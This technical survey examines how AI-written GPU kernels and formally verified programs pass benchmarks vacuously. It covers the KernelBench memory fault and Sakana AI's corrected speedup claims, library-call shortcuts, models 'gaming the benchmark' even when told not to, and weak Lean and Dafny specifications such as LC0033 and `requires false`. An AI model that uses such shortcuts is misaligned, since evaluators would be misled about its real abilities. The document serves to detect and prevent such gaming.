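The third form depends on the order in which the benchmark runs the reference and the tested kernel. The memory a program receives for its output often still contains earlier data. KernelBench ran the PyTorch reference immediately before the tested kernel, and Baronio and colleagues found that the kernel could then receive the reference's output memory with the correct numbers still in it. If a kernel wrote only the first quarter of its output, the other three quarters came from the reference. If it wrote nothing, the benchmark compared the reference's answer with itself.

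The stricter comparisons that catch bad softmax and ReLU kernels would not help here. The leftover numbers match the reference output exactly, so they pass at any tolerance. Negating the inputs doesn't help either, because the reference runs on the negated inputs first and leaves the correct results in memory. A model can also benefit from this fault by accident. A kernel that doesn't write the last block of its output would normally fail, but here it passes and runs faster because it skipped that work.

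The best-known public case is the "AI CUDA Engineer", which the Japanese company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. It used language models to write kernels and an evolutionary search to improve them. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim of speedups "as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch. The technical report called the collected kernels "A Verified CUDA Kernel Dataset".

Within days, Sakana AI published a correction, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025) reproduces. In it, the company thanked outside readers, including one called main_horse, for testing the kernels. It acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory fault in the benchmark software, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check, as *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) also reports. This account fits the fault that Baronio and colleagues describe.

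Sakana AI's later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, reported another large correction with a different cause. The new system's average speedup on Levels 1 and 2 fell from 3.13x to 1.49x when the researchers excluded flawed tasks, most of which had an inefficient PyTorch baseline. On one of them, a kernel that multiplied by a diagonal matrix was 51 times as fast as PyTorch. The kernel did the work itself, so its pass was not vacuous, even though the slow baseline exaggerated its speedup.

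Nvidia's paper *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside review of Sakana AI's original kernels for 57 problems. A language model read the fastest correct kernel for each problem and moved on to the next fastest whenever it rejected one. It read 450 kernels and accepted one each for 52 problems, with an average speedup of 1.13. The implied total of about 400 rejections does not give a rejection rate for the whole archive of some 30,000 kernels, because the review began with the fastest, where shortcuts are most likely. The model also never ran the code.

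### What the remedies establish

Each remedy answers a different question about the candidate, the program under test:

| Remedy | What a pass establishes | Library call | Uncalled kernel | Result left in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the source code | The code contains no banned text | Caught if on the list | Caught if the code that replaces it is on the list | Missed |
| Run the candidate first, or clear the memory | The output did not come from the reference's run | Missed | Missed | Caught |
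| Record kernel launches | At least one custom kernel ran | Caught if no custom kernel runs as well | Caught if no other custom kernel runs | Caught only if no kernel ran |
| Credit only attributable work | The candidate's kernel accounts for the measured time | Caught | Caught | Missed without a further check |
| Test in a full application | The application still works well | Missed | Missed | Caught |

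Baronio and colleagues searched the source code and gave no reward to answers that contained PyTorch's neural network functions or the Python keywords `try`, `except` or `pass`. This check is easy to run, but it covers only the workarounds the researchers had already seen, and `pass` has many legitimate uses. AutoTriton's rule was weaker still, because it required an answer to contain a kernel but not to use it.

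Telling a model not to take shortcuts has mixed results. Hari and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on 59 KernelBench problems in four configurations, then repeated the runs with instructions not to rely on PyTorch or game the benchmark. Attempts that used only library kernels fell from 536 to 95 across all four configurations, and from 345 to 51 in the configuration that had the most of them. But attempts that a reviewing model classed as gaming, for example because they skipped a step of the computation, rose from 97 to 126.

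To keep a kernel from passing with results the reference left in memory, Baronio and colleagues ran the tested kernel before the reference. This may not be enough when a benchmark tries several inputs, because the memory could still hold the reference's answer to the previous input. That answer is normally wrong for the new input, but it is correct in tasks whose answer is always the same. Filling the output memory with an impossible value before each run would fix this.

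Liu and colleagues' training environment records each Triton kernel as it launches, and marks an answer as incorrect if none launches. It runs every answer in PyTorch's training and evaluation modes, because one answer had skipped the real computation in training mode, the default. Hari and colleagues similarly check CUDA attempts with a profiler that lists the kernels that ran. An attempt counts as "PyTorch-only" if all of them have the names of known library kernels.

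This filter can change a score considerably. When GPT-5-mini wrote kernels in a compact language designed by Hari and colleagues, its average speedup was 1.27, but it would have been 2.28 with PyTorch-only answers included. GPT-5.2's average was 2.85 after all the filters and 5.34 without them, though most of that gap came from other kinds of gaming, including fixed outputs. The filtered averages may also somewhat understate ability, because the researchers applied the filters only after the runs. An agent that found a shortcut early could use its remaining attempts to refine it instead of looking for a legitimate solution.

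A launch record cannot establish that the new kernel did anything important. Liu and colleagues show an answer that uses its own kernel for one simple summation and leaves everything else to PyTorch, which they call "lazy optimization". If the replaced operations take up a share s of the original running time, the speedup cannot exceed

1 / (1 − s).

A higher speed threshold indirectly checks that the kernel did a substantial part of the work. Replacing 10% of the work can give a speedup of at most 1.11, and a speedup of 1.2 requires replacing at least a sixth. On Level 2, 30.6% of AutoTriton's answers were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch, but only 9.2% were at least 1.2 times as fast.

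*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan et al., 2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend processors, ties the score to the kernel more directly. Its rules forbid passing the task to a framework or a preinstalled kernel, and an answer earns points for speed only if the measured time can be attributed to the candidate's own kernel. Compiling is worth 20 points, correct outputs 30 and speed normally up to 50. An answer that matches the speed of Huawei's own implementation gets 75 points, 25 of them for speed. If its work can't be attributed to the candidate's kernel, it loses those 25 points but could keep the other 50 unless another check rejects it. Precompiled code still needs a manual review because the benchmark cannot automatically check where it came from.

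*RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests kernels inside real software. Its 31 tasks come from changes that developers had accepted into frameworks such as PyTorch and vLLM, a system for running language models. The benchmark runs unit tests on each kernel, then installs it in the framework, checks whether a language model loses accuracy, and measures how quickly the model responds. Averaged over five models, 43% of answers passed all the unit tests, but only 19% succeeded overall. The difference consists of kernels that reduced accuracy or slowed the system down, so it is not a rate of vacuous passes.

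They argue that it is hard to do well on such tests without a real improvement. That is convincing for a kernel that does nothing, because the application doesn't first run a reference that leaves the right answer in memory. But an answer only has to reach 98% of the speed of the developers' version, so a library call can still pass, and a user of the framework would have no reason to object to it.

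### The hardware limit

Comparing a kernel's time with the GPU's physical limits, which would flag the ReLU shortcut, can also expose a kernel that left its work undone. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4096 by 4096 matrices in the 16-bit format bf16 on an H100. Each of the 4096² entries in the result needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, so the standard method takes

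2 × 4096³ ≈ 137 billion operations.

An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion of these operations a second, which gives a minimum time of

137 billion / 990 trillion per second ≈ 0.138 milliseconds.

Reading both matrices and writing the result takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. This memory traffic can overlap with the arithmetic, so the minimum runtime is the larger of the two times. A reported time of 0.05 milliseconds is below that minimum, so the kernel cannot have done the whole multiplication.

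A kernel can stay within the speed limit without doing all the work itself. One that computes half of the result at 40% of the GPU's top speed takes a plausible 0.17 milliseconds or so. A call to cuBLAS also stays within the limit, because the library runs on the same hardware. Hari and colleagues flagged every attempt that was more than 10% faster than the limit (below about 0.124 milliseconds in this example), but few attempts were. They found the analysis behind the limit more useful as a description of the required work, which they gave to the model that reviewed the code.

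An impossibly fast time may also mean that someone calculated the limit wrongly. When a kernel beats the limit in CANN Bench, Gao and colleagues check both their derivation of the limit and the measurement.

### How much library use is legitimate

Suppose a PyTorch program runs a convolution that takes 9 milliseconds and then three simple operations that take 1 millisecond each, for a total of 12 milliseconds. A sensible engineer might keep the convolution from Nvidia's cuDNN library and write one kernel that does the other three operations in 1 millisecond. The program would then take 10 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.2x. A custom convolution could easily be slower than Nvidia's and cancel the gain.

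This answer shows that the model can make a PyTorch program faster, but the pass is vacuous if the benchmark is meant to test whether the model can write a fast convolution. Baronio and colleagues saw the same pattern on Level 2, where even a stronger model combined simple operations such as ReLU and left the convolution in PyTorch. They wanted the model to learn the hard part, so they gave no reward to answers containing any of PyTorch's functional operators. That makes sense for training, but in a benchmark of practical engineering the same rule would reject the best program.

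*MusaCoder* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) takes the strictest position. The team, from the GPU maker Moore Threads, trains models to write every kernel from scratch, without Nvidia's libraries, and counts falling back on PyTorch as a separate kind of failure. The team wants models that can support new operations and chips, for which a tuned library may not exist yet. CANN Bench is less strict and lets a kernel use low-level building blocks as long as the kernel does not pass the whole operation to existing code.

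Hari and colleagues call PyTorch-only answers valid but exclude them because their study is about writing kernels. Many of GPT-5-mini's fastest answers used only PyTorch and beat the original program by combining PyTorch operations more efficiently. For someone who only wants faster code, 2.28 is the more relevant average, while 1.27 is the better measure of how well the model writes kernels. The choice matters most on hard tasks. Every Level 3 problem had at least one PyTorch-only attempt, as did 14 of the 19 problems at Level 2 and 12 of the 32 at Level 1.

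A benchmark could avoid much of the dispute by naming the operations in each task that need a new kernel, then checking the launch record for library kernels that do the same job. It could also report the share of GPU time spent in the candidate's own kernels. That share is 10% in the convolution example (1 of 10 milliseconds) and would be zero for a copy of the PyTorch program.

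## Benchmark specifications that an empty list satisfies

A proof that a program meets its specification covers every input, so it needs no tolerance, and results left in memory can't help a program pass. The vericoding benchmark, which Bursuc and colleagues released in September 2025, supplies the specification, and the model writes the program and the proof. A model solved one of the sorting tasks with a program that always returns the empty list. Its proof was valid because the specification was too weak to rule that program out.

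### Problem LC0033

The task is to sort a list of whole numbers and remove the duplicates, so [3, 1, 3] should become [1, 3]. The specification, written in Lean, requires three things:

1. The program returns a result.
2. For every number x, x ∈ result ↔ (x ∈ input ∧ result.count x = 1).
3. The result is in ascending order, though neighbours may be equal.

Here ∈ means "is in", ↔ means "exactly when", ∧ means "and", and result.count x is the number of times x occurs in the result.

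The empty list meets all three requirements:

1. The program returns a result, namely [].
2. For any x, the left side is false because nothing is in the empty list. The right side is also false, because x occurs zero times in the result and not once. It makes no difference whether x is in the input. "Exactly when" holds if both sides are false.
3. The list has no neighbours that could be in the wrong order.

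Many other lists pass too. If x is not in the result, both sides of the second requirement are false, as they are for the empty list. If x is in the result, the left side is true, so x must come from the input and occur exactly once. The second requirement therefore means only that the result contains numbers from the input, without repeats. Together with the third, it allows every strictly increasing list of numbers from the input. Each distinct value can be included or left out, and the order is then fixed, so an input with d distinct values has 2^d accepted results. Only the one that includes every value is intended. The task's example has six distinct values, so the specification accepts 64 results for it.

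For the input [3, 1, 3], there are four:

| Result | Original specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 3] (intended) | Accepts | Accepts |
| [] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [1] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [3] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [3, 1] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [1, 3, 3] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [1, 2, 3] | Rejects | Rejects |

The original specification forbids unsorted, repeated and invented numbers, but it never requires a number to appear. The mistake was to put the condition about counting inside the "exactly when". A corrected version is:

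1. The program returns a result.
2. For every number x, x ∈ result ↔ x ∈ input.
3. The result is strictly increasing.

The empty list now fails on [3, 1, 3], because 3 is in the input but not in the result. The count is no longer necessary, since a strictly increasing list cannot contain duplicates.

### Weak specifications in the score

The vericoding benchmark has 12,504 specifications: 7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. Bursuc and colleagues took them from verification benchmarks, ordinary programming problems and the documentation of mathematical libraries, and used language models to translate many of them from one language to another. They keep specifications that do not compile in a separate folder. After this and other quality checks, 10,868 tasks remained for the experiments.

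Nine models usually had five attempts at each task, and saw the verifier's error messages after the first. At least one model solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. The best single model for each language solved 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%, respectively. These figures exclude 4,006 Lean tasks from an earlier benchmark, FVAPPS. Bursuc and colleagues report those separately because their specifications are weaker and allow more trivial solutions. GPT-5 solved 38.0% of them, about twice its rate on the other Lean tasks.

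To look for bad translations, the researchers had a language model compare each translated specification with its original. They also read five randomly chosen successful answers for each combination of language and source. In this sample, roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. One weak specification they print is for convolution, an operation that combines two lists of numbers. It constrains only the length of the result, so a list of zeros of the right length would satisfy it.

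These percentages come from perhaps 120 answers and are not estimates for the whole benchmark. The sample covers only successes, which probably over-represent weak specifications because those are easier to meet. It also gives the same weight to a source with 3 solved tasks as to one with about 560.

The flawed tasks still counted toward the score. Bursuc and colleagues call them "perfectly valid vericoding tasks, just different tasks than originally intended". This view has some merit. The models received no description in English, so the model had not been told to sort anything, and the empty list was a correct answer to the specification it was given. The caption to LC0033 describes the model as exploiting the specification, but elsewhere the researchers write that models "correctly" gave trivial solutions to weak specifications, which seems fairer. The pass is evidence that the model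 can meet a very easy formal specification, but not that it can write a verified sorting program.

An ordinary test would have caught the problem. The task file includes the example with six distinct values and its correct answer, but in the printed version that line is only a comment, so Lean ignores it.

### What CLEVER promised

LC0033 comes from problem 34 of *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which adapts 161 of HumanEval's problems to Lean. CLEVER also requires the model to write its own specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden reference, a step that the vericoding benchmark omits.

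Thakur and colleagues knew of this danger and say in their abstract that they avoid specifications that "leak implementation logic or allow vacuous solutions". They criticise FVAPPS for a task about the cheapest way to win an election. Its specification requires only that the cost is not negative, stays below a limit and is zero in a few simple cases, so a program that always returns 0 meets it. For CLEVER, people wrote each specification by hand, which took 25 minutes on average, and spent another 15 minutes reviewing one another's work.

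One of the paper's own illustrations has the same weakness. Problem 72 asks whether a list is a palindrome (the same forwards and backwards) with a sum of at most w. The obvious specification is

result ↔ (palindrome ∧ sum ≤ w).

This is complete, but a model can copy the right-hand side into its program. To prevent that, Thakur and colleagues use four conditions:

- If the result is true, the list is a palindrome.
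- If the result is true, the sum is at most w.
- If the list is not a palindrome, the result is false.
- If the sum is not at most w, the result is false.

The last two only restate the first two, and none of the four requires the result to be true. A program that always returns false therefore satisfies them all. This is antecedent failure, as in the hardware formulas, because "the result is true" never happens. Rewriting the specification to hide the answer removed half of what it required.

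### How many specifications are flawed

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports the most thorough audit so far. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 wrote their own specification for each CLEVER problem from the English description and tried to prove it equivalent to the reference. When that was impossible, the agent had to explain why with an argument or a counterexample. The audit found 80 of the 161 reference specifications arguably wrong, including those for problems 34 and 72. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. At the time of the audit, they were still preparing the repairs for the next version.

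Many of the specifications in this half of the benchmark are too strict. The most common Lean mistake, found in 15 problems, was to write "and" instead of "if ..., then ...". Problem 49, for example, involves division by a number p. Its specification requires p to be positive instead of assuming that p is positive, so no program can satisfy the specification when p is 0. Other specifications describe the wrong task.

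Based on the audit's one-line summaries, roughly 14 of 161 specifications, or about 9%, are as weak as LC0033. Eight summaries name a trivial program that passes. Four of these programs return empty output, three return a fixed answer and one returns the unchanged input. Another six summaries describe the specification as vacuous or always true. This may be an undercount, since the summaries are short and may omit trivial solutions to other specifications.

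Other methods found fewer faults. According to Sosso and colleagues, one group tested CLEVER's specifications on many automatically generated inputs and flagged 18, of which 16 had postconditions that were too weak. Another group's random tests found counterexamples for 10 problems. The 16 is close to the 14 above, so specifications that are wrong in other ways may account for much of the gap between 18 and 80.

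Weak specifications are easy to overlook because a model can still complete a proof, whereas an impossible specification makes the proof fail, which may lead someone to investigate. When Claude wrote programs and proofs for the reference specifications, it reported a fault in 44 of the 81 problems with a flawed specification or helper function and completed a proof for another 34. Those 34 make up about a third of its 104 successes, though not all are vacuous, since some of the specifications are wrong only in unusual cases.

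The flaws still lowered Claude's score overall. It succeeded on 70 of the 78 problems without known faults (90%), but on only 65% of all 161 problems. Correcting the specifications would therefore remove some undeserved passes and probably add a larger number of deserved ones.

Few comparable figures exist for other benchmarks. In an earlier experiment, Sosso and colleagues gave provers the reference programs and specifications from *VERINA* (2025), another Lean benchmark, and the provers found errors in 6 of 189 tasks. The experiment relied on errors coming up during proof work, so it could easily have missed weak specifications.

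### Trying trivial programs

Before releasing a benchmark, a designer can test for the fault in LC0033 by asking a prover to verify a program that always returns the empty list. If the proof succeeds, the specification is too weak, unless the empty list is the correct answer for every input. The designer can also try programs that return a constant, such as 0 or false, and the identity program, which returns its input unchanged. These programs would have exposed the faults in problems 34, 72 and at least six others.

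They would have missed problem 12 in *CLEVER*, which asks for the longest string in a list, or None if the list is empty. Its specification has two halves:

- The result is None exactly when the list is empty.
- The result is a longest string from the list.

The specification joins its two conditions with "or", though both should hold. For a non-empty list, any string satisfies the first condition, even one that is not in the list. A program that always returns None fails on a non-empty list, and one that always returns "zebra" fails on the empty list. The identity program does not apply, because the input is a list and the result is a single string. A program that returns None for an empty list and "zebra" for any other would pass, but the designer would have to think of it.

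A quick repair can also make a specification pass this test without solving the problem. If the only change to LC0033 were to require a non-empty result for every non-empty input, the empty-list program would fail, but the specification would still accept 63 of the 64 results in the example. Failing to prove that the trivial program meets a specification is also weak evidence that it doesn't, because the prover may have missed a proof. An input on which the program breaks the specification would prove that it doesn't.

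### Trying wrong outputs

Another approach is to take an input with a known answer, change the answer, and check that the specification rejects the wrong answer. Trying a string that was too short would have exposed the fault in problem 12. For LC0033, the choice of wrong outputs matters because only an output with a number missing reveals the fault. A designer who tried [3, 1], [1, 3, 3] and [1, 2, 3] on the input [3, 1, 3] would see all three rejected and might conclude that the specification was sound.

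*VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of competitive programming problems in Verus, combines such negative tests with manual review. Automatic generation can produce many more test cases than a person would write. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), automatically generated tests caught errors in two specifications that a language model judge had already approved. But these tests can still miss a fault that affects only untested inputs.

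As a control, designers can also submit whole programs that are wrong. A contributor who added SPARK-language tasks to the vericoding benchmark describes such a control in the forum post *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*. It also fails any answer for which the prover generated no checks, a mistake the contributor admits to making once.

### Proving that the answer is unique

If a task has only one right answer for each input, the designer can try to prove that the specification allows only one:

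if the specification accepts both r₁ and r₂ for the same input, then r₁ = r₂.

This is false for LC0033, because its specification allows both [] and [1] for the input [1]. It is true for the corrected version, because any two accepted results contain the same numbers, and a set of numbers has only one strictly increasing order. Unlike the other tests, this proof covers all inputs and all wrong outputs.

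Proving that a specification accepts at most one result does not show that this result is correct. CLEVER's problem 89 asks for a program that encrypts text by shifting letters, but its specification reverses the direction of the shift, so it describes decryption. A specification that accepts no result at all also passes this uniqueness test vacuously, since there are no two results that could differ.

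A designer can rule out both problems by proving that a trusted program meets the specification. VeriContest includes such a proof for every task, using programs that an online judge has accepted. This proof alone would not have exposed the flaw in LC0033, because a correct sorting program also meets that specification. If the specification also allows only one output for each input, it accepts exactly what the trusted program returns, so any remaining error must be in that program.

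*Vero* (2026), a benchmark of larger verified projects, lets agents prove that a task is faulty by showing that the reference program violates the specifications, that no program can meet one of them, or that they contradict one another. All three proofs concern specifications that demand too much, so none would apply to LC0033. *Vero* could also accept a proof that the specification allows two different results for one input.

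A failed uniqueness proof would count against a specification only where the answer should be unique. In CLEVER's problem 32, the task is to find a root of a polynomial, and the specification accepts any number that brings the polynomial close enough to zero. Many results are correct, so the uniqueness proof fails even if the specification is sound. For such tasks, the designer has to prove instead that every accepted result is good enough, or test the specification with trivial programs and wrong outputs.

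## Model-written proofs that prove too little

In the sorting task LC0033, the benchmark supplied the weak specification, and the model could not change it. Other systems give the model an English description and have it write the specification, the program and the proof. The model can then make its proof easier by choosing to prove less. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways to do this: weakening the postcondition, strengthening the precondition until it excludes the difficult inputs, and inserting an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof.

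### Impossible preconditions and empty postconditions

A proof shows that if the precondition P holds before the program runs, the postcondition Q holds afterwards. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that either of two choices makes this claim true of every program. If P is impossible, the claim applies to no input, which is antecedent failure again. If Q is always true, any output satisfies it. In Dafny, a model can write these as `requires false` and `ensures true`. Leaving out the postcondition has the same effect as `ensures true`.

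In a larger project, other verified code that calls the program might expose either fault. The verifier requires every caller to prove that the precondition holds, which can't be done if the precondition is impossible. If a caller's own proof depends on a property of the result, an empty postcondition won't establish that property. Most benchmark tasks are a single function with no callers, so the faults go unnoticed.

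A postcondition can also be true but irrelevant to the task. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of returning the largest number in a list. The model's postcondition requires only that the result is at least 0, and its program returns 0. The proof is valid, even though the right answer for [5, 3, 7] is 7. The postcondition would rule out a program that returns −1, but the pass is still vacuous because the postcondition has nothing to do with finding a maximum.

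### Keeping the specification fixed

When the benchmark supplies the specification, the evaluator can check that the model has not changed it. *AxDafny*, by Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), describes an agent that writes Dafny programs and proofs, along with a benchmark of 250 competition problems. The agent's answers go through three checks in addition to the verifier:

- Every original precondition and postcondition must still be in the file.
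- A text filter rejects constructs that bypass the proof, such as `assume`, which tells Dafny to accept a statement without proving it.
- A language model looks for tricks that the other checks miss, such as redefining a term in the postcondition so that it is always true.

Read literally, the first check would let a model keep all the original conditions and add the precondition `false`. The benchmark's scoring rule prevents this by forbidding any change to the supplied specification. Ma and colleagues' system also requires an exact match, so it catches added conditions as well as missing ones.

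Breen and colleagues also checked their own benchmark for vacuous specifications before releasing it and found no missing or trivially true postconditions. They then submitted placeholder programs and, for the 234 tasks where their method worked, programs that return a constant or an empty output. None of these programs verified. A language model flagged 14 of the 250 specifications as not matching the problem, and the researchers corrected them. One had allowed a solution to pick the same object twice.

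The agent solved 127 of the 200 easy and medium problems. When Breen and colleagues translated those programs into Python and ran the original competition tests, 38 passed and 89 exceeded the time or memory limit. None failed because of a wrong answer. The lack of wrong answers is encouraging for the specifications, but the programs that exceeded a limit might have given wrong answers on the tests they didn't finish.

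If the model writes the specification itself, the evaluator has no original to compare it with and needs another way to judge it.

### Verified programs without postconditions

Vempaty and colleagues argue that a single verification rate merges three questions: whether the verifier accepted the program, whether the proof is tied to a named specification, and whether that specification captures what the user asked for.

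They answer the second question with a simple check of the program's text, which they call a gate. It applies to systems that put the specification and the program in separate files. The specification file S defines named predicates and functions, such as `MaxCorrect`, which should state what makes a result the maximum. If the program has postconditions E₁, ..., Eₙ, the gate accepts it when

n ≥ 1 ∧ ∃i, ∃p ∈ Preds(S) : p ∈ Ids(Eᵢ).

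Preds(S) is the set of predicates and functions that S defines, and Ids(Eᵢ) is the set of names in the postcondition Eᵢ. The program must have at least one postcondition that mentions a predicate or function from the specification file. The check takes less than 10 milliseconds.

Vempaty and colleagues include the condition n ≥ 1 so that a program without postconditions cannot pass vacuously. The condition is redundant, because the formula also requires at least one postcondition to mention a predicate, and a program without postconditions already fails that requirement. It would matter if the gate instead required every postcondition to mention a predicate, because a program without postconditions would satisfy that requirement vacuously.

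They tried the gate on a system from Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula (2025), in *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation*. This is a chatbot that answers requests for Python code by writing a Dafny program, verifying it and translating it into Python. Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt it with Claude Opus 4.7 and made ten attempts at each problem in three Python benchmarks:

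| Benchmark | Attempts | Accepted by the verifier | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs that pass the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, the verifier accepted 1,625 programs, of which 86 had a postcondition and about 31 passed the gate.

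The prompt includes a sample answer that encourages this result, and Opus 4.7 mostly followed its pattern. The sample, which finds the first occurrence of 13 in a list, has a method without a postcondition, followed by a main method that lists three examples as `expect` statements. Dafny's verifier assumes that an `expect` statement is true, and the program checks it only at run time. A method that always reported that there was no 13 would therefore verify, although it would fail the second example when run. The verifier still checks that the program terminates and never reads past the end of a list, but without a postcondition it doesn't check that the answer is right.

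Vempaty and colleagues blame the metric, not the chatbot. Most of the programs were right, since 92.6% of the HumanEval attempts passed the benchmark's ordinary tests. Li and colleagues had also judged their original system by running tests, and it passed them on 127 of 164 problems. The tests are good evidence that these programs are correct, and the 99.1% adds very little.

### What the gate can and cannot detect

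The 1.9% needs as much care as the 99.1%. The gate looks only for a name, and a postcondition can be meaningful without a name or meaningless with one. For the maximum task, the possibilities include these:

| Postcondition | Rules out 0 as the answer for [5, 3, 7] | Passes the gate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| The result is at least 0 | No | No |
| `MaxCorrect`, defined as "the result is at least 0" | No | Yes |
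| `MaxCorrect`, defined as "true" | No | Yes |
| The result is in the list and no element is larger | Yes | No |
| `MaxCorrect`, defined as "the result is in the list and no element is larger" | Yes | Yes |

Vempaty and colleagues state both limits, which mean that some of the 98% of accepted programs that fail the gate may not be vacuous. Stronger evidence is that 94.7% on HumanEval have no postcondition at all, so their specifications place no constraint on the output. Another 3.4% have a postcondition that mentions no named predicate, and some of these may be adequate.

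The prompt is a likely but untested explanation, because the experiment used only one model and did not vary the prompt. A postcondition also does not indicate a better program. On HumanEval, 80.2% of the programs with a postcondition passed the tests, compared with 94.2% of those without, possibly because the model wrote postconditions more often for harder problems.

### Verified programs that fail tests

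Vempaty and colleagues developed the gate for their own system, VCG, in which separate AI agents write the specification, the program and the proof. In an internal audit, about 27% of the components Dafny had accepted failed the gate, though the researchers say confirming this figure would require the original records. They then made the gate part of the system, so all 18,008 verified components in their later experiments pass it.

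Some of the resulting programs were still wrong. The researchers ran hidden tests on Rust programs in which every component had a verified proof:

| Benchmark | Fully verified programs | Failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 1,080 | 124 (11.48%) |
| LeetCode problems from *VeriContest* | 1,545 | 229 (14.82%) |

Such a failure could come from a specification that is too weak, an error in the translation from Dafny to Rust, a time limit or a faulty test, so 11.48% and 14.82% may overstate the share of bad specifications. They may also understate it, because a correct program passes its tests even if its specification is too weak.

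The second effect seems to be much larger. When Vempaty and colleagues applied VeriContest's own checks to the 1,316 LeetCode programs that had passed the tests, only 535 (40.7%) passed. The checks also reject specifications that are too strict, so not all of the other 781 proved too little. But running a program evidently reveals little about the quality of its specification.

### Sound and complete specifications

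A specification is sound if it accepts only correct behaviour, and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour. An empty postcondition accepts everything, so it is complete but unsound. "The result is at least 0" is unsound for the maximum task because it accepts 0 for [5, 3, 7]. It is also incomplete if the list can contain negative numbers, because it rejects −3, the right answer for [−5, −3].

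These definitions follow *VERINA* and *VerusEval*. *VeriContest* swaps the two terms and calls a specification that accepts wrong answers "incomplete".

Suppose P and Q are the precondition and postcondition of a trusted reference specification, and P′ and Q′ are the model's. VERINA's definitions are:

| | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | P ⇒ P′ | P′ ⇒ P |
| Postcondition | P ∧ Q′ ⇒ Q | P ∧ Q ⇒ Q′ |

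The arrow means "implies". The preconditions run in the opposite direction because a stricter precondition leaves the program fewer inputs to handle. A P′ that no input can satisfy is unsound, since every input that the reference allows would have to satisfy it.

One VERINA task is to remove the element at position k from a list. Positions start at 0, so in a list of five elements k must be less than 5. If a model writes a precondition that requires k to be less than 4, the precondition is unsound because it excludes the last element. If the precondition allows k to be 5, it is incomplete because a correct program need not handle a position that doesn't exist.

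To score a specification, VERINA first has an AI prover attempt the four implications. If the prover fails, VERINA tests them on concrete inputs and outputs. A proof or a counterexample settles whether an implication holds. If the specification only passes the tests, VERINA reports that the implication "might hold". When a model writes everything itself, VERINA requires a proof that the program meets the reference specification, so writing an easy specification doesn't help the model.

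VeriContest relies more heavily on tests. Its tool Post2Exe turns a postcondition into a program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. This program must accept the correct outputs and reject the wrong ones. VeriContest gets wrong outputs by running deliberately broken solutions and by altering correct outputs. On average, a problem has about 246 correct outputs and 2,255 wrong ones. For the maximum task, the postcondition "the result is at least 0" would accept the correct output 7 for [5, 3, 7], but it would fail because it also accepts 0.

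Post2Exe could convert 85% of the benchmark's own postconditions. It cannot convert those that range over infinitely many values, so people had to review them. Post2Exe found 60 postconditions that accepted a wrong answer. One was for a task that asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. It accepted the positions −9 and −8.

Writing a correct specification is much harder for models than writing the program. In VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.51% of the problems and a correct specification for 57.16%. It produced a correct specification, program and proof together for only 6.76%.

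### Three checks on 7,081 specifications

Wang and colleagues give the best picture so far of what verified specifications contain. They had four systems write specifications and proofs for 762 tasks in Verus, using five models in all. Of the 13,716 resulting files, Verus accepted 7,134, and 7,081 of those contained the program that the task was about. The researchers applied three checks to each:

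| Check | Reason for a flag | Files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Triviality | Verus proves that the precondition is impossible or the postcondition always true | 104 (1.5%) |
| Test cases | The specification gives the wrong verdict on an input or output | 1,672 (23.6%) |
| Comparison with the reference | Verus fails to prove one of four implications like VERINA's | 3,765 (53.2%) |

Only 2,995 files (42.3%) passed all three checks. Completely empty specifications were rare, whereas 94.7% of programs in the chatbot experiment had no postconditions. The main reason is probably that these systems explicitly prompt for a specification.

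Partly empty specifications were much more common. One task is to return a shortest list from a collection of lists. A model's postcondition required the result to have the right length but didn't require it to come from the collection. Given a collection of [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9].

The comparison flagged 3,765 files, but it probably overstates the number of bad specifications, because Verus may have missed some proofs. Only 44.7% of the flagged files, or about 24% of all accepted files, had a counterexample or a proof of triviality. Many of the others may differ from the reference only by being stricter, since 42.5% of the flagged files were provably sound, and so at least as strict as the reference.

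Sometimes the error was in the reference. For a task that asks for the smallest number in an array, all 11 accepted specifications, from five models, required the result to be in the array, but the reference did not. After Wang and colleagues repaired the reference, 10 of the 11 matched it. The last one failed only because VerusEval compares postconditions without assuming the precondition that the array is not empty. VERINA's formula includes the precondition and would have avoided the problem.

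Wang and colleagues found that 69.4% of the accepted specifications were provably sound. The other 30.6% include weak specifications and sound ones for which Verus found no proof. The tests cannot fully separate the two, since they detected 334 (80%) of the 415 postconditions that the researchers deliberately weakened.

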